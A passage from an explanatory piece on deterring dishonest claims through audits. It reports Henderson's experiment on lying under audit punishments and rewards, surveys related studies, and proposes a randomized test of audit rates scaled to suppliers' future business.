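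| Chance of an audit and its effect | Average gain from lying | People who lied |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0.50 | 24% |
| 1%, liar loses $1 | $0.49 | 15% |
| 1%, honest person gains $1 | $0.49 | 27% |
| 10%, liar loses $1 | $0.40 | 10% |
| 10%, honest person gains $1 | $0.40 | 34% |
| 1%, honest person gains $10 | $0.40 | 16% |
| 1%, liar loses $1 or honest person gains $10 | $0.39 | 7% |

People who cared only about money would have lied in every version, but about three-quarters told the truth even when nobody could check. Punishments reduced lying more than their size would suggest. A 1% chance of losing $1 lowers the value of a lie by one cent, but lying fell by about a third. That drop could be due to chance, since each group had only about 120 people. The evidence that the 10% punishment reduced lying is much stronger.

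The deterrence condition depends only on the gap between what honest people and liars can expect, so punishments and rewards that create the same gap should work equally well. In Henderson's experiment, the 10% punishment and the 10% reward left the same gain from lying, but 10% of participants lied under the punishment and 34% under the reward. A principal who raises the later odds of claimants who pass an audit may therefore get less honesty than one who lowers the odds of those who fail. Small rewards may even increase lying, though the rise from 24% to 34% is only weak evidence of this.

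Each person in this experiment made a single decision for a few cents or dollars. Losing a dollar is an immediate loss, whereas a lower chance of winning in later rounds is uncertain and distant. The experiment couldn't measure how people discount such later losses.

The students in Cason and Gangadharan's study and the players in Embrey and colleagues' games also departed from what theory predicts. A principal who audits just often enough to deter a fully rational claimant should expect some claimants to lie anyway and others to be honest even without audits.

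### The test that is missing

None of these studies made the chance of an audit depend on a claimant's own later odds of winning, which is the central idea of AdaAudit. Acea came closest, since it audited at random and counted the results in later awards, but it chose which sites to audit without regard to how much each supplier stood to lose. Feeding America has no audits, Henderson's participants had no later rounds, and the inspections in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment led to fines.

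Under the theory, a supplier that can expect 50 more contracts should need only a tenth as many audits per contract to stay as honest as one that can expect five of the same value. A company like Acea could test this by randomly assigning some suppliers to audit rates set this way and the rest to a single common rate, with the same number of audits overall, and then inspecting a random sample of both groups' work. It would need to look most closely at suppliers with little future business, because a common rate is too low for them according to the theory.
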